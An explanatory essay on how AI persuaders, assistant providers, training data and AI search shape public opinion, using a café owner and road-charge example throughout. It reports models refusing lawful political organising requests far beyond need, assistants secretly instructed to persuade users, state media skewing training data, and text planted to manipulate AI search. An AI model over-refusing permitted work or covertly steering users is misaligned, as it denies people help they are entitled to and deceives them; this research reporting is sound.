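In a major election, both sides can afford AI persuaders. If they reach the same voters and are equally persuasive, their efforts roughly cancel out, but neither side can safely stop because its rival would then be the only one persuading. Voters might learn more from hearing both cases, as Gentzkow and Kamenica's result suggests, or they might just receive twice as many dubious claims. The efforts don't cancel out if one side reaches far more people, as the car-park company does in the table.

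Many political decisions have only one organised side. Suppose a council is considering a technical change to parking licences that would earn the car-park company £500,000 a year and cost each of 20,000 residents £25. Together the residents would lose as much as the company gained, but none of them would spend many evenings fighting over £25. The company would hire a lobbyist even without AI, but AI would also let it talk to residents who have never heard of the change and will probably never hear the case against it.

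The experiments give some reason to expect AI persuasion to have larger effects on obscure issues. Chatbots moved opinion much further on a Massachusetts ballot measure than in the race between Trump and Harris, and AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about an issue. An obscure issue resembles the case in the 100-policy example where the lobby publishes its lenient study and nobody answers it. Institutions probably have more to gain from AI persuasion on such issues than in a presidential race.

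However, obscure issues are also where AI could most help one determined opponent. If nine councillors will decide the licence rules and have to read every objection, a resident can get their attention without paying for it. She needs to understand a dull document and write a good reply, which used to require a lawyer or a lot of free time. An AI could help her do both in an evening. But she first has to find out that the council is considering the change, and the company has no reason to tell her.

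### Persuading people by offering them something

A persuader can also change a policy to suit people, rather than change what they believe about it. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them why. A campaign for the road charge could learn that the café owner's main worry is the cost of deliveries, get the council to exempt them, and win her support honestly, instead of spending months telling her that she will be fine.

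Binder compares this kind of persuader to a market maker, a trader who profits by standing between buyers and sellers. The example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate. The job had little formal power, and its two previous holders had both lost their seats. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as available to trade. Senators got seats they preferred, and Johnson gained influence over them, although many disliked and distrusted him. An AI could keep track of what far more people want and find deals that no human would notice.

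A series of honest bargains could concentrate power without anyone being deceived, so the result may still be unsafe even though this account makes persuasion look much less sinister. Each person may be better off accepting a deal, even if they would prefer that the dealmaker not become so powerful. Someone who refuses loses the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

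Binder thinks competition might help, because rival dealmakers would have to offer better terms and a "guardian-angel AI" might compare the offers on a person's behalf. But a dealmaker with slightly better AI could use its profits to learn more about people and find even better deals, until it had no serious rivals.

One politician's career isn't enough evidence that most persuasion works this way, and the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no deals to offer. But if Binder is right, cheap conversation gives the biggest advantage to those who also have something to trade. Johnson's method depended on the influence he had, as leader, over who got which seats. In the town, the council can exempt deliveries and the car-park company can offer the café's customers free parking. The residents' group can explain its case just as well, but it has much less to offer.

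## Who decides what everyday assistants say?

The provider of the café owner's assistant decides much of what it tells her about the road charge. The residents' group and the car-park company can rent the same chatbot, but neither decides what her assistant says. If a million people ask whether such charges work, the default answer might begin with the fall in traffic or with the shops' losses, and it might leave out their later recovery. The provider's choice reaches everyone who asks, without having to win each person's attention as a campaign must.

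Equal access to AI doesn't remove this influence. Any user can ask for the other side, but someone who doesn't know a finding is missing has no reason to ask for it. The provider has this influence even without a political aim, because every answer must leave something out. Some observers think today's defaults favour expert opinion, but an owner or a government could use the same controls for other purposes.

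In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods developers use to stop models from giving harmful answers can also be used for censorship and manipulation. Filtering the training data takes enormous resources but has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat facts missing from its training data. Rewriting a model's instructions is quick and cheap but changes the model only superficially.

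### State media in the training data

A model first learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, so anyone who publishes a lot of freely available text there may influence it without the provider's help. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence for China in a series of studies.

The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matches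 came from known government or news sites, so a provider couldn't remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal exactly what data they train their models on, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

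To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese, further training on one of three sets of documents:

- news that the government had scripted;
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, on the same topics and dates;
- other Chinese web text.

After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had the same effect, but it was weaker. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country".

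The effect was strongest in Chinese, so the team asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Questions from real users produced a similar pattern in several commercial models. Across 37 other countries with a language spoken mainly there, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

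Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations. Chinese writing produced without official involvement may also be more favourable to China than English writing is, and the answers of a model that is weak in Chinese may be unusually easy to shift. The comparisons record which answer is more favourable but not by how much, so a slightly warmer phrase counts the same as a flat denial. Together the studies are good evidence that state media affects commercial models, but they don't establish how much it affects a typical answer.

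The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional, but governments now have a reason to seek it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent outlets blocked the crawlers, not because propaganda surged. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages. People who speak languages with little online text may therefore be the most exposed.

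Training data can also lean politically without any government's involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in six open datasets. The models' positions on policy issues correlated strongly with those in the data (0.88), but the comparison covered only eight issues and can't prove that the data caused the models' lean.

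### Post-training and government rules

During post-training, people or other models compare a model's possible answers, and the developer trains it to give answers more like those rated higher. The provider chooses the judges and writes their guidelines.

Governments can dictate some of those choices. China's 2023 rules require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or government authority. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the regulator has each provider prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

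*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order's title refers only to the government's AI, so its scope looks far narrower than the Chinese rules. But a company that adjusts a model to please federal customers might give everyone else the same model. Ball and Hackemann also describe pressure on American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Requiring assistants to be neutral gives influence over their answers to whoever decides what counts as neutral.

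### How Grok's answers changed

An assistant usually also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider writes and the user doesn't see. The best-documented political changes to these prompts involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

In 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). That July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had new instructions to assume some information from the media was biased.

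The *New York Times* measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could evidently influence Grok's answers, but he could not control them precisely.

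In May 2025, a change to Grok went badly wrong, and it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Many people noticed, which is partly why Grok is the famous example. Smaller, unannounced changes would be much harder to catch.

### What models refuse to help with

A provider can also decide which requests its model refuses. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activities, such as organising a petition. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in English.

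| Developer | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among China's internet censors, who allow some criticism but suppress posts that could lead people to organise. The models were less selective, though, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Most of the models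 could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests. Companies may find it safer to refuse too much than too little.

Users can at least see a refusal. But when the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests sidestepped them without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

Liu, Yu and colleagues can't say whether China's regulations caused this pattern, because training data or general caution could contribute. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because organising there can be dangerous.

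### Sources and planted text

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so the sources they use also affect what they say. In July 2025, the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

Before the 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude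 pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). That suggests its sources shaped its picks, though it may have lacked enough information about the candidates to choose without them.

These figures exaggerate how one-sided the models are in ordinary use. If forced to choose, a model with only a slight preference for one party could pick that party every time. The researchers also used the interface for software developers, and *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused to answer the same question.

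Outsiders can try to influence an assistant by planting text for it to find. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) explains that, in AI search, the same model selects the sources and writes the summary. Someone who knows the model's biases could exploit them at both stages. In July 2026, the *New York Times* reported that politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them.

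State media could have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect. It is much less clear how often planted text changes the answers ordinary users see.

### Advertising in a conversation

Advertisers can pay to influence an assistant's answers, if the provider allows it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI products by April 2026.

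The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading AI models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

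| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

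Placing sponsored books first made little difference, but having a chatbot argue for them nearly tripled their share compared with search. A warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim than when the promotion was openly labelled.

The stakes were low, since the books were free and most participants later gave theirs up for a dollar. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were probably no worse than the others. A choice between two unfamiliar novels is also much easier to influence than a political opinion.

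### Do slanted assistants change political opinions?

In an early experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants didn't know which version they had. They asked it about obscure political topics, then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

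People generally moved towards the model's side, even when it was not their own. After talking with the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. After talking with the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. There were exceptions, such as obscure policies that liberals usually favour, where the liberal model raised support no more than the neutral model did, perhaps because the neutral model also raised it.

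These participants had to consult the model about politics, and the researchers measured their views straight away. A much larger experiment tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

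The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still never saw a mention. The mentions were also weak, more like passing remarks in a conversation about household bills than sustained arguments. Among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

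The average shift was small, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. Even so, an assistant that many voters use could move average opinion more than a campaign's texts do. But ordinary use would probably have a smaller effect, because Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move.

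The experiment tests an assistant that slips an issue into conversations about other topics. A provider might have more influence by slanting its answers to people who ask about the issue themselves. Velez and colleagues came closer to testing this before the main experiment, when they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A version that secretly presented social media favourably moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, compared with a balanced version. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101.

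Few people give an assistant that opportunity. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The café owner's assistant could probably influence her more by answering her question about the road charge than by mentioning the charge while helping with her accounts, but she may ask only once.

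### What limits a provider's power?

A user who dislikes one assistant can switch to another. In the eight-week experiment, people with the slanted assistant were more likely to think it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other participants, but the researchers were paying them, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have left.

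Competition limits providers' power less when rival assistants share a slant. Ceron and colleagues found similar policy positions across the training datasets they examined. Waight and colleagues found signs of state media in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so switching between them wouldn't avoid that influence. When assistants lean in opposite directions, people may choose the one that agrees with them. Competition would then limit each provider's power without making answers more balanced.

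Running an open model lets people avoid a provider's hidden instructions and advertisements, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. An American company that builds a product on a Chinese model could therefore unintentionally pass some of China's political restrictions on to its customers. American institutions already use Chinese models. Velez and colleagues, at Columbia and Yale, ran their assistant partly on DeepSeek V3.2. A company can train some restrictions away, but only if it knows about them, and it may never test a customer-service bot on Chinese politics.

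A reputation for bias makes an assistant less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other party. These people argued back more, and the model's persuasive effect on them was 28% smaller.

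In that experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists, so the warning made people less willing to accept corrections. An accurate assistant can therefore lose trust as easily as a slanted one. A politician who dislikes an assistant's answers can call it biased whether or not it is.

Outside researchers can also measure bias. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in an assistant's answers, so auditors could ask the same questions regularly and look for changes. A broad slant across many topics would be easier to find than one on a single issue.

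But auditors may not see what users see. OpenAI objected to the Convovo study because it tested the developer interface instead of ChatGPT. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants' political bias also depended on the user's politics. In its 7,500 test conversations, an invented user revealed their politics through small talk before asking a political question. Grok adapted its answers even on contentious subjects where the user had revealed no view, such as gun control. An auditor who asks each question once from a blank account would miss this.

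## How do AI answers and AI-ranked feeds change what people see?

An AI answer can give a one-sided picture even if nobody has steered the model or planted text for it to find. Even when every sentence is true, the answer's omissions, order and wording can change what a reader believes.

### Two accurate summaries

A search engine could summarise the road-charge trial in either of these ways:

- "The charge cut traffic by 12% and made bus journeys four minutes faster. Shop takings dipped by 5% in the first six months but had fully recovered after eighteen."
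- "Shops lost 5% of their takings in the first six months, and trade was back to normal only after a year and a half. Traffic fell by 12%, and buses were four minutes faster."

Both summaries contain all four findings, and a fact-checker would pass both. But the first describes a success with a minor early problem, while the second describes harm to shops with some benefit for bus passengers. They put the findings in a different order and differ in a few words, such as "dipped" and "lost".

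Both summaries could also omit a comparison with similar towns that had no charge. If takings there fell by 4% over the same six months, the charge would probably account for only about 1 percentage point of the 5% drop. A café owner who read both summaries and noticed their slants would still overestimate the charge's effect.

*Believe Me*, from the newsletter restructurednews, gives the example of two true and thorough stories about immigration, one about overstretched city services and the other about refugees fleeing oppression. Readers of such stories need a "frame-check", which is much harder than a fact-check.

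*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes an answer ChatGPT gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. But scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

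### From question to answer

Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, describe how assistants search the web. An assistant usually has no index of its own, so it relies on a search engine and then processes the results. A viewpoint can disappear at each step:

1. Retrieve. The model rewrites the question as one or more searches. If the café owner asks whether the charge will hurt her, and the model searches only for "road charge shop losses", it may never find the evidence on buses. A local newspaper that ranks low in the search engine may not appear either.
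2. Select. The model chooses a few pages from the results, perhaps favouring websites its developer trusts. It may drop the one page that interviews shopkeepers.
3. Summarise. The model merges the pages into a single account. A disagreement between two sources can become one confident sentence.
4. Cite. The model attaches links, which may not support the sentences beside them. A reader who follows them can't see which pages the model found and dropped.

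The broadcasters found failures at the last two steps. Czech Radio asked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, what China exports. Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one side's view. When VRT questioned Perplexity, an AI search service, the answer listed nine VRT articles but used only three, and one of the unused articles was about a 2012 mumps outbreak.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found that the answers to 5.7% of questions about politics cited no sources.

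### Do AI answers use a narrower range of sources?

AI answers typically link to fewer pages than traditional search results do. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found an average of 4.3 links per AI answer and 10.3 per page of traditional results. But ten links to the same few newspapers would offer less variety than four links that change with every question, so researchers also look at how often the same sources recur.

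Kerche and colleagues compared the news outlets that four AI models and three search engines drew on. They wrote questions about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries and sent 49,207 requests, varying the language and the user's location. For English questions about a single country, every model drew on a smaller pool of outlets than the search engines did. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French, the results were mixed, and Grok drew on a wider pool than the search engines.

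When people searched from their own country in its own language, AI models also gave them a smaller share of domestic news outlets than search engines did. The share was 41.3% for search engines and between 3.6 and 11.6 percentage points lower for the models. The researchers tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the size of the gap may have changed.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) found that in the typical country, AI systems' news citations were more concentrated among a few outlets than people's visits were. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Two outlets with half the visits each would score 50² + 50² = 5,000, while a 90–10 split would score 8,200. The score for AI citations ranged from 1.23 times the score for visits (for Grok) to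 2.08 times (for Gemini).

Carragher estimates that the concentration of news ownership in the US would rise by 33.3% if all of Google's search traffic passed through its AI summaries and readers followed the citations. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised it by 9.9%. But nobody has shown that readers follow citations this way. AI systems cite few sources by design, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable.

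Other studies differ on whether AI search favours big websites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI search linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary search did, linked to obscure sites less often, and gave less varied answers in every category of information. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that AI search engines cited slightly less popular sites than ordinary search did. Fewer than half of the links in Google's AI summaries matched its top ten ordinary results.

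On balance, the evidence suggests that most systems narrow the range of news sources people see, but the effect varies greatly between systems. Carragher found that readers who consult several systems see a meaningfully wider range than those who rely on one.

### Few readers visit the original

Readers can make up for a poor summary by opening its sources. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click through to news sources from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette.

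People may overstate how often they check sources. Carragher cites a 2026 field experiment in which readers clicked on about one in twenty AI citation links. That rate is closer to what people report than it looks, because answers contain many links. *Synthetic Sources?* counted an average of nine in answers that had any, so someone who opened one link in every second answer would click on one link in eighteen.

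People seem to use AI mainly for convenience. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in which 64% of people said they use AI because it gives faster and easier answers, and only 21% because its information is more reliable. In the previous week, 57% had seen an AI answer in their search results, including people who had never chosen to consult an AI.

Publishers earn money from visitors, so fewer visits could eventually leave less original reporting to summarise. Small publishers have lost 60% of their search traffic, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat reported by PPC Land. AI summaries may not have caused all of that loss. Local newspapers are often the only ones to report on a town's road charge, and if they close, AI summaries can't include what they would have found.

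### How accurate are news answers?

For the 2025 study by the EBU and BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45%:

- 31% had poor sourcing, such as a missing link or a link that didn't support the claim;
- 20% had significant inaccuracies;
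- 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need.

The 45% covers several kinds of problem, and an answer could have more than one, so it doesn't mean that nearly half were false. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about a third for the other three assistants. One reason may be that the assistants were asked to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini's answers were often presented as based on that material but didn't link to it. The study didn't compare the assistants with people, so it can't show whether a hurried reader with a search engine would have done better.

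The assistants were already improving. The share of answers that the BBC found to have significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions built on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught this falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports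 that chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. That is a concern because many people see those summaries without asking for them.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But some presented old figures as current, and some described a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) likewise reports that chatbots can get their facts right but fail on context and judgement. As assistants make fewer false statements, omissions will make up a larger share of the remaining problems.

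### Answers that nobody else sees

A newspaper publishes the same story to all its readers. If its front page leaves out the recovery in shop takings, a rival can quote the story, a councillor can complain, and the paper can print a correction for the same readers. An assistant's answer to the café owner appears only on her screen, and her neighbour might ask the same question and get an answer that includes the recovery. Critics have no public version to respond to, and correcting the model won't inform people who have already read the old answer.

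The broadcasters' study contains a possible example of AI answers varying by location. Radio-Canada and the Belgian broadcaster VRT both asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada was that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's answer to VRT was that he was mainly targeting the European Union. Each answer focused on the audience's own region, but they came from different assistants, so the difference may have had nothing to do with location.

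A single bad answer is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant omits the recovery in 30% of its answers, a researcher who asked 100 times could estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to that wording, language, location and week. Kerche and colleagues note that their method also can't measure the effects of months of earlier conversations.

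Outsiders also can't see every step an AI takes to produce an answer. Kerche and colleagues could get the pages that GPT-4o mini cited but not the ones it found and rejected. Checking is slow even when the evidence is available. The broadcasters' journalists reported that verifying one answer could take several hours.

The provider can learn much more than outside researchers because it can examine real conversations and the searches behind them. Outside researchers may soon learn more in Europe, because in August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives approved researchers the right to request data from OpenAI.

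### Re-ranking the feed on X

Social media feeds are also personalized, and the platform usually decides how to rank them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found a way to change the ranking without the platform's help. *Science* published their experiment in November 2025.

The participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 completed the study in the summer of 2024. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model scored every political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as polarising if it had at least four of these features.

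After three days without changes, the researchers ran two randomised experiments for a week. In one, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, it added polarising posts from other people's feeds for half the participants. The control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

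| Change to the feed | Exposure to polarising posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarising posts | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More polarising posts | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The effects are small and imprecisely estimated, but they point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. The researchers equate them with about three years of the long-term change in Americans' partisan hostility. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had faded by the final survey. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. The experiment measured feelings about opponents, so it doesn't show that re-ranking changes views on policy.

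Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues instead used a language model to target posts by what they said. They also found no significant change in how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, which suggests that a platform could offer a calmer feed without losing much business.

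The experiment shows that someone other than the platform, possibly the user, can control the ranking. A person could install a similar tool and set it to show fewer insults or more local news. In the experiment, though, the researchers chose the ranking, and 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. A platform could presumably make feeds more hostile without most users noticing either. The tool also worked only in a desktop browser and could reorder only the posts it could access, because X holds the full set.

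### Asking for what a summary leaves out

Readers can question an AI assistant, which they can't do with a feed or a newspaper. In a Reuters Institute survey of people in 45 markets who use chatbots for news, the most common use was asking follow-up questions (42%), while 33% asked whether a source was reliable and 30% wanted news that was easier to understand. Checking sources was especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. A third of users said they were drawn to chatbots because they could get news translated.

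These uses can repair some of the damage that selection does. Even without knowing which finding is missing, the café owner can ask what a supporter of the charge would say, or ask for a link to the trial report and a plain explanation of how the researchers measured takings. If the assistant mentions the towns without a charge, she learns something that neither summary included. A feed would probably never have shown her a technical report on shop takings.

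The benefit depends on people asking chatbots questions, and those who do tend to follow the news closely already. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. Someone who only glances at the AI summary above the search results sees the information selected for it without asking any questions about it.

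## Do people who consult assistants become better informed and less divided?

A café owner who questions her assistant about a road charge may learn things that a search summary left out. If millions of people did this and got similar answers based on expert knowledge, the public might become better informed and less divided. People learn about politics from assistants, but only about as much as from an ordinary web search. The evidence that assistants bring political opponents closer together is much weaker, and an experiment with 4,088 Americans found no sign that they do.

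### Why assistants might spread expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams made the hopeful case in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits the essay with the word "technocratising". Williams starts with social media. In the passages that Roper quotes, he argues that platforms helped populism mainly by exposing voters to popular views that elites had marginalised, including conspiracy theories and quack science, and by making it easier to organise around those views. Platforms also earn money from attention, so sensational posts are profitable whether or not they are true.

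AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and a hospital or an accountancy firm won't pay for a model that gets drug doses or tax rules wrong. They also risk lawsuits and bad publicity if their models give dangerous falsehoods. Williams expects these pressures to keep assistants' answers close to expert opinion.

Assistants can also answer one person's questions at length, which experts seldom have time to do. A transport economist might write an article about the road-charge trial, but won't spend an evening explaining to a café owner why takings in towns without a charge matter. The café owner can get that explanation from her assistant, and can ask the same question five times without embarrassment. In the 2024 experiment with GPT-4, patient answers to people's own doubts reduced their belief in conspiracy theories.

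Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" proposed by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand at first hand, and wanted the bureaus to assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. His plan was openly elitist, since he also wanted to put the public "in its place", whereas the public at least chooses what to ask a chatbot.

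Matthews expects people's views to converge because a language model behaves much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context, and because rival models are trained on very similar text. Matthews's example is an argument on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok's answer was that she hadn't, which annoyed many of the conservatives who had come to the thread through Elon Musk. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

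That is a good example of an assistant contradicting its owner's political allies, but the dispute was over what a video showed. Models could describe a video the same way and still give politically different answers about taxes.

### A simulation with convergence built in

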